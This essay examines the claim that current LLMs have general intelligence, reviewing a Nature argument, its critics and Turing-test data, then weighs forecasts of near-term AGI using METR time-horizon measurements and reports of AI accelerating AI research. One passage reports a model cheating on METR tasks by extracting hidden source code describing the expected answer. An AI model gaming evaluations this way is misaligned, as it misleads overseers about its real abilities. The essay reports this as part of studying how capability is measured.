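1. Individual humans have general intelligence, which consists of enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability.
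2. General intelligence therefore cannot require what individual humans lack, such as perfection, mastery of every subject or superintelligence. It does not require a humanlike way of thinking either, since the human brain is only one possible design.
3. People recognise general intelligence in one another from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and the same should hold for machines.
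4. Current LLMs provide more evidence of this kind than people normally ask of one another.
5. The best explanation of that evidence is that LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. According to Johnson, the Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level covers gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level would require revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the superhuman level would disqualify nearly every human.

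Some psychologists would reject the argument's starting point. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Alison Gopnik as saying that no general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". She thinks that cognitive abilities can work against each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Chen and colleagues set this view aside as too far removed from most debate about AI. They can do so because, in Johnson's account, Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Even if nobody has general intelligence, the question of how machines compare with people remains.

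### What the Turing test measured

Their best-known evidence is that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The figure comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which one was the person.

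Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in studies. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each. Jones and Bergen prompted some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave the others only background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

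| AI system | Chosen as human by undergraduates | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance against it, meaning they pick it as the human at least 50% of the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which is strangely high, because they would have picked it only about half the time if they could not tell it from a person at all. They must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, presumably because the slangy, introverted persona GPT-4.5 played matched their idea of a human better than the real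 humans did.

The games tested reasoning very little. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style to justify their verdicts, and not knowing something could make a witness seem more human. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it was vastly more capable. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

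Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They report that three systems reached at least 50% in the study as a whole. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so in the short games, so GPT-5 must have passed the longer test.

The study shows that some 2025 LLMs could hold a short conversation in character, which is enough for the lowest level of evidence in *Nature*. The argument depends much more on the expert level, so it would lose little without this study.

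### Parrots and extrapolation

Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) counts ten objections that Chen and colleagues answer. Critics say that LLMs are parrots, lack world models, understand only words, and have no bodies, agency or sense of self. They also say that LLMs learn inefficiently, hallucinate, bring too little economic benefit, and have an alien kind of intelligence.

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that LLMs recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that LLMs have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems. This refutes the claim that LLMs must fail, but it doesn't show how much a problem can differ from those in the training text before they fail.

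A commenter under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that LLMs can only interpolate, which means staying within the range of their training examples, and cannot extrapolate beyond it. For example, a system trained on temperatures from 10 to 20 degrees interpolates at 15 and extrapolates at 40. But the commenter adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too.

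Another commenter objects that this distinction breaks down for data with very many features. A simple case shows why. Suppose a system has seen 1,000 examples, each with $d$ independent measurements from the same distribution as those of a new example. On any one measurement, the new example is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 1,001, so it lies between the smallest and largest earlier values with probability 999/1001. The probability that it does so on every measurement is

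$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^d.$$

If the measurements are independent, the chance that a new example falls within the old range on all of them is 99.8% with one measurement, about 14% with 1,000, and about 2 in a billion with 10,000. Almost every new example therefore lies outside the old range in some respect, even if a person would find it ordinary. This shows that "they only interpolate" has no clear meaning until somebody says which features count. It does not prove that LLMs extrapolate in an interesting sense, because the features of real text are not independent and a network may rely on the few that matter.

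The same commenter considers the inner workings of LLMs better evidence. Researchers have found attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story introduces an invented character called Zorvan Pell, such a head helps the model write "Pell" the next time "Zorvan" appears, though the name was never in its training data. The rule is very simple, but the network is doing more than parroting because it applies the rule to new material.

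### Words and the world

Critics also object that LLMs know only words. Chen and colleagues answer that language is an extremely powerful means of capturing knowledge about reality. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that a text needs a reader to turn it back into knowledge. A person can summarize an astrophysics paper convincingly without mastering the subject, and only an expert in the audience would notice.

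A commenter on Leiter Reports cites a finding by some law professors that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to the models learning from judges' written opinions, which often leave out the reasons behind the decisions. This is a real limit of training on text, but law students share it and still have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs lack world models by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a system has some model of mugs and floors if it correctly says what would happen to a mug dropped on a carpet and to one dropped on a stone floor. This standard is much easier to meet than LeCun's, because the predictions can be in words and the system does not have to use them to plan its movements. It also does not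 require an internal representation of the kind that researchers found in the Othello network. The philosopher Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues here assume what John Searle denied.

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to produce good answers to questions in Chinese, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. He would say the same about a language model that answers questions about mugs, but this is not an objection to calling the model AGI if AGI only requires the ability to do cognitive tasks.

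### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues consider it a human-centred bias to require a body for intelligence. People would accept that an alien who communicated only by radio, or a brain kept alive in a vat, was intelligent. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

On Daily Nous, Will Conner answers that few critics demand a human body, since many of them gladly call octopuses and other molluscs intelligent. He says these critics think intelligence requires feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it. He also notes that Hawking did have a body. Hawking grew up with the full use of it, so his case shows that a mind can keep its intelligence with very little movement, but not that a mind could acquire intelligence without ever having moved. LLMs are the best available evidence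 on whether it could, and a critic cannot dismiss them merely because they learned in an unusual way.

Daniel Story raises a consistency problem. If AGI means doing almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task, then the radio alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues can avoid this problem if they restrict the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but then their conclusion is about a narrower ability than human intelligence as a whole.

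On agency, they concede that LLMs do not form their own goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Conner considers this argument hasty, because he thinks it plausible that general intelligence must include forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly.

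The oracle is a good example of intelligence without initiative, but a poor guide to jobs that consist mostly of deciding what to do next. A manager who helped her staff only when they asked exactly the right question would be doing her job badly. The concession therefore rules out AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, but not on the grid of Morris and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues treat a sense of self in much the same way, as something humans have but intelligence does not need. They also reject economic standards, saying that speed and profit may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

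### Learning efficiency and hallucination

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that LLMs learn inefficiently by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true, but chess is one skill, and the question is about general intelligence. If both masters now had to learn Go, most people would bet on the faster learner. The example therefore supports Chollet's position more than theirs.

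Chen and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that LLMs hallucinate. They say that hallucination is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and state them with confidence. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher on Daily Nous, objects that LLMs make mistakes completely unlike human ones. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, and expects that her errors would match those doubts.

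The human tendency to err answers the complaint that LLMs make mistakes, but not the complaint that they fail to signal them, which is about calibration. A well-calibrated speaker who is 90% sure of each of 100 statements gets about 10 wrong, and listeners know roughly how much to rely on her. Someone who is certain of all 100 and gets 10 wrong makes as many errors but gives no hint which statements to check.

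In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the LLMs tended to answer confidently, even when the input marked the evidence as uncertain. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

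### Lookup tables and good imitations

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues on Daily Nous that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone, so even a perfect record on every test would not satisfy him. In principle, he writes, a huge lookup table could store a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any test taken through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent.

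No such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if only 10 words made sense at each point, there would still be $10^{100}$ sequences. Maudlin knows this but considers it irrelevant, because his point is about what the word "intelligence" means.

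The lookup table argument succeeds as a point about the meaning of "intelligence". But the argument in *Nature* can rest on behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as its definition, and then the size of the table matters a great deal. A network with a few trillion weights can store replies to at most a tiny fraction of the conversations it can handle. It must compute most replies from something far more compact, which requires finding regularities that hold across many cases. The lookup table is therefore not a serious alternative explanation of what LLMs do.

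Maudlin has a better argument, which is that humanlike writing is weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than in a person, or in an alien that evolved independently, because engineers trained LLMs on human writing. Similarly, shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would be right to look more closely if they knew that a nearby factory was making excellent imitations. Salvaggio makes the related charge that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then judge it by those signs.

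This charge is serious for the Turing test, where the model's whole task is to look human. It matters much less for a new mathematical problem, because imitating a mathematician's style doesn't make a wrong proof correct. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His other examples, such as consoling a lonely person, have no similar test of correctness.

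In a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci objected to treating people and LLMs as comparable black boxes. Vannacci argues in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of the concept of intelligence, whereas engineers designed LLMs and know the principles on which they work. But engineers can know how a network learns without knowing what it has learned. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the abilities of LLMs emerged.

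When critics object to how a system works and deny that it is intelligent even though it passes a test, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that the critics should improve the test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject this as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour without reference to mental states. Their example is an experiment from 1964 in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody would conclude from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

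But the reason to doubt the pigeons is that they would fail almost any other task involving people. Likewise, the experiment on news sources found a difference in behaviour, in how LLMs responded to uncertain evidence. Both examples show that a narrow set of tests can mislead and that the remedy is to test more widely. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that similar behaviour gives no insight into the processes behind it. If that were true, nobody could learn anything about another person's mind from an exam or a conversation.

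### Has the meaning of AGI changed?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones, and that it now means high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Commercial pressure encouraged the change, because companies can train their models to do well on these tests. They argue that LLMs fall short of the original standard because LLMs lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

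They are right that high scores can overstate real ability, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave the same warning about exams. Their historical argument is less convincing. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard, but that definition measures only rewards, which conflicts with their complaint about judging by behaviour. Gubrud's earlier definition was different, so the term never had one fixed meaning for Chen and colleagues to abandon.

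Other critics think the term "AGI" is misleading. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence. Readers may then picture science-fiction robots, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside. The post also doubts that human-level intelligence is a single thing, and describes it as a tangle of related abilities. It therefore answers the question in the article's title with yes in one sense and no in another.

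### Matching one person's range

The argument in *Nature* needs a way to compare different mixes of abilities. Chen and colleagues say it is unfair to expect an LLM to master every subject, because no individual does. But people and LLMs have different kinds of gaps. A lawyer who cannot prove theorems in topology lacks a skill that almost everyone lacks, whereas an LLM might prove the theorem and draft the contract but fail at something nearly every adult can do.

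On Leiter Reports, a commenter described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several LLMs to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter blamed the way developers attach image software to language models, and expected a fix within one to three years. The example shows how uneven LLMs' abilities could be in early 2026, though it is little evidence of what they will be able to do later.

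Whether such gaps matter depends on how one compares the range of tasks a model can do with the range a person can do. Suppose a list has 1,000 cognitive tasks. Nearly every adult can do 300 of them, and a typical adult can also do 100 of the other 700, which are specialist tasks. A model that can do 200 of the common tasks and 600 of the specialist ones can do 800 in total, twice the adult's 400. By that count, it easily matches an individual human, yet it fails at a third of what almost everyone can do. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the list, since a single subject such as mathematics could supply hundreds of entries.

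It would be fairer to require nearly all of the 300 common tasks, plus some specialist ones. Ordinary adults meet this standard, so it does not demand perfection or universal mastery. It also fits Chen and colleagues' opening definition better than a count does. As they point out, humans cannot control eight arms independently as an octopus can, so an intelligence need not have every ability found in nature. But "human-level" refers to human abilities, and the missing tasks in this example are human ones.

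The unevenness of LLMs' abilities also weakens Chen and colleagues' complaint that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs provide. People have good reason to do this, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain a difficult contract can almost certainly also find the ear on a drawing of a possum. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make the same observation about exams, noting that an employer can learn much more from a human candidate's results than from a model's. Since nobody can assume that an LLM's abilities go together this way, asking it to demonstrate more of them is not a bias against machines.

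The evidence should also come from one system, just as we wouldn't credit one person with her whole family's achievements. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but other models won the olympiad medals. The newest models probably combine more of these abilities than any single model did in 2025. This is therefore more a flaw in how Chen and colleagues present the evidence than a reason to reject their conclusion.

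Another complaint about fairness is that LLMs have far more memory, data and energy than any person. One commenter on Leiter Reports likens this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its speed with a bird's, and claiming to have achieved flight. The commenter suggests holding energy and space equal when comparing machines with people. That would be a sensible way to measure efficiency, but in judging what a system can do, the source of an ability matters only if it makes the ability fragile, as when a model recalls an exam answer that it could not work out.

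The best defence of Chen and colleagues' position is that some people also lack common abilities. On Daily Nous, David Duffy compares LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who cannot form lasting new memories and often fill the gaps with invented ones. He does not think such deficits deprive anyone of general intelligence. If he is right, an LLM's lack of lasting learning does not by itself rule out general intelligence either.

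But a patient with severe Korsakoff's syndrome usually needs help with daily life and could not do most jobs. She has general intelligence in the sense that she can reason and converse about almost anything, and current LLMs have a good claim to that kind too. If AGI means a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks, it also requires the ability to form lasting new memories, which she has lost. Winning more olympiad medals would not show that LLMs have this ability.

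## The case that AGI is arriving now or within a few years

Chen and colleagues argued from published evidence, but the most widely reported claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived came from company leaders. Between September and November, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each announced that AI had reached or passed some human standard. The claim that AGI will arrive within a few years has stronger support, because researchers have measured how fast AI systems improve and how much these systems help to build their successors.

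### The declarations of autumn 2026

Brockman ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He therefore did not commit to any definition, including OpenAI's own. He was also launching a product, and OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing (Exame, 2026, *Estamos na era da AGI?*).

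Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected reactions in Australia. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" because it doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools.

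Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days after Astra's launch that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year. Expansión noted that he gave neither a definition nor further evidence.

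Gary Marcus called this an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) adds that Marcus has his own ten-point definition and thinks Astra meets one or two of the points. Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning whether one counted "this model, the last one, or the next one". His claim is very hard to test because it fits three different models.

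On 2 November, at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, Altman said AI had mostly been less smart than the smartest scientists at the start of the year, and "now it's mostly smarter than them". He did not say how he compared a model with a scientist, and his claim was about ability rather than AGI, a term he has dismissed as marketing. The National, whose editor interviewed him on stage, reports in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI had just agreed to supply its models to the state oil company Adnoc and the technology group G42.

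Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quotes Altman as saying of white-collar jobs that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of that". *UAE world's most forward-looking country for AI adoption* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports a milder claim, that AI can do many parts of some white-collar jobs. Neither version meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, because a person may still be in charge of a job when AI does many parts of it.

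Musk made the strongest claim, posting on X on 22 November that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, according to El Cronista (2026). He named no model and gave no specific evidence, but he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that an Anthropic researcher had just announced proving with Claude. Musk owns a competing AI developer, so he gains from enthusiasm about AI even when a rival's model causes it. LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions.

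Although a commercial interest does not make any of these statements false, nobody can check them without a definition of AGI, and they add little to the evidence that Chen and colleagues had already presented.

### Forecasts of AGI by 2028

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, has been more careful. He distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his two-part test for minimal AGI. The system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

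Legg has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% since 2011, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he was still comfortable with that figure for minimal AGI and thought it premature to declare AGI achieved. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised it to 65% after a series of scientific results involving AI. The article names no interview or document for the new figure, so it remains unconfirmed.

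Keeping the same figure for 15 years amounted to a change of view, because the same probability now covered less time. A 50% chance spread evenly over 17 years is about 4% a year. Spread from September 2026 to the end of 2028, it is about 26% a year, and a 65% chance spread from late November to the same deadline is about 40% a year.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has revised his forecast faster. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but in October 2026 he gave 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. He apparently expects solutions soon, and as head of Google's AI laboratory he has both inside knowledge and a commercial interest.

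### How METR measures a time horizon

The strongest argument for the near-term claim, which does not depend on such forecasts, is that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially for years, and that a few more doublings would produce systems able to carry out long research projects. If those systems still lacked an ability such as continual learning, they could help to find it, so current language models would not have to be enough by themselves.

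The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This differs from how long the model itself can work. A model with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

METR collected mostly software tasks of very different lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes 66 small steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and at the other end research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks, recorded how often each model succeeded, and fitted a logistic curve. One can write such a curve as

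$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $k$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. If $h$ is two hours and $k = 1$, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the estimates for several models:

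| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, which covered a longer period, was seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The Information reported that METR's November 2026 update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

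### Why long horizons are uncertain

METR warned in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Once a model completes nearly every task, the point at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data.

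Suppose METR used only ten tasks of eight hours each, with $k = 1$. A model that completed seven would have a horizon of about 19 hours. Eight successes would give 32 hours, and nine would give 72, so one lucky run could double the result. METR uses many more tasks, but its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Cheating also makes horizon estimates uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

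The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale by adding much longer tasks. According to Faisal, it put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that the times people take on the added tasks are estimates. An error in those estimates would carry over into the horizon.

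### From 16 hours to a month of work

If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, the time until it reaches $h_1$ is

$$T \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right).$$

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 13.5 months. Other plausible inputs give quite different answers:

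| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 23.7 |
| 5 hours (low end for Claude Opus 4.6) | 4 months | 20.2 |
| 66 hours (high end for Claude Opus 4.6) | 4 months | 5.4 |
| 40 hours (roughly GPT-6 Astra) | 3.6 months | 7.4 |

All of these results fall within two years. To get from them to AGI, however, one has to assume that:

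- the starting horizon is roughly right;
- the doubling time stays constant, so that computing power, money and ideas keep arriving fast enough;
- month-long tasks are hard in the same way as day-long ones, and do not demand something new, such as learning a field over several weeks;
- progress on software carries over to other cognitive work;
- success half the time is good enough.

*METR Time Horizons* expects the doubling time to lengthen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and companies can no longer increase that share so quickly. Even so, it says the pace suggests AGI in about three years. The November 2026 update shows no slowdown yet.

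People who expected the trend to fail early have mostly been wrong. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and wrote the next month in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the ones for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. This supports extrapolating software horizons for another year, but it doesn't support the assumption that other kinds of work will follow the same trend.

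### AI that speeds up AI research

Exponential growth could become faster still if AI systems improved the methods for building AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, each system would develop a better successor without human help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives company figures that outsiders cannot check. It estimates that from March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents working without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

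OpenAI also asked staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they mostly credited people, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

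METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but much less certain in attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

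The blogger Zvi draws the boldest conclusion, as he thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). He notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out serious gaps in the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

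A large gain for individuals can produce a small gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half of all research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The total time falls to $0.5 + 0.5/12 \approx 0.54$ of the original, so the company works 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the company would be only twice as fast. Any further speedup depends on the half that people still do, such as choosing research directions or waiting for experiments.

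### Reliability

A system that fails half the time could not replace an accountant. With $k = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. But Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially. On these assumptions, reaching 80% success on month-long tasks would take two doublings, or eight months, longer than reaching 50%.

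Low reliability also matters less when results are easy to check. If three independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct result, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. But repeated attempts, like errors in a long chain of thought, are rarely independent. The delay also grows with the success rate required. Even if progress didn't slow, models would reach 99% success on month-long tasks more than two years after reaching 50%.

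### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR itself listed ways in which its original tasks were simpler than real ones. A computer could score every task, so none depended much on judgement. No task involved coordinating or competing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few carried a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

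The direction of the bias matters because reinforcement learning also favours tasks that computers can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November update supports this warning. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

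In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that agents there manage far shorter tasks than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. The length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If its two groups of tasks took three and six hours on average, the same curve with $k = 1$ gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and about 3 hours in October. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 13 times as long, so Naam is right about the level. But the internal horizon doubled about every four months between March and October, which is close to METR's trend. Naam's estimate of growth is slower because it uses a shorter period and a stricter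 success rate. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

If the starting point is 3 hours instead of 16, reaching a month of work takes 5.8 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. On these figures, accounting for messy work delays the near-term forecast by less than a year and doesn't refute it. Witkin's "almost nothing" is therefore too strong for research and programming, but it may be right for jobs such as managing a team or negotiating, where nobody has collected comparable data.

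### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Suppose a gain in ability leads, through better research, to a further gain $r$ times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \qquad \text{if } 0 \le r < 1.$$

If $r = 0.5$, the feedback doubles the original gain and then fades. The sum grows without limit only if $r$ is at least 1. Better tools raise $r$, and it falls as the easy improvements run out or when researchers have to wait for computers to finish experiments.

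METR's estimate for Anthropic does not settle the value of $r$, because a company can work twice as fast and still have $r$ below 1. OpenAI's own numbers suggest a much smaller speedup. It measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although OpenAI's agents were doing 11 times as much work per researcher as before. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Anthropic's figure also includes unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference.

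Zvi's forecast of self-improvement within a year depends on feedback being as strong as METR reported at Anthropic and continuing to grow. The forecast of month-long software tasks by 2028 depends only on the present trend continuing for about two more years.

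## The case that the question matters little

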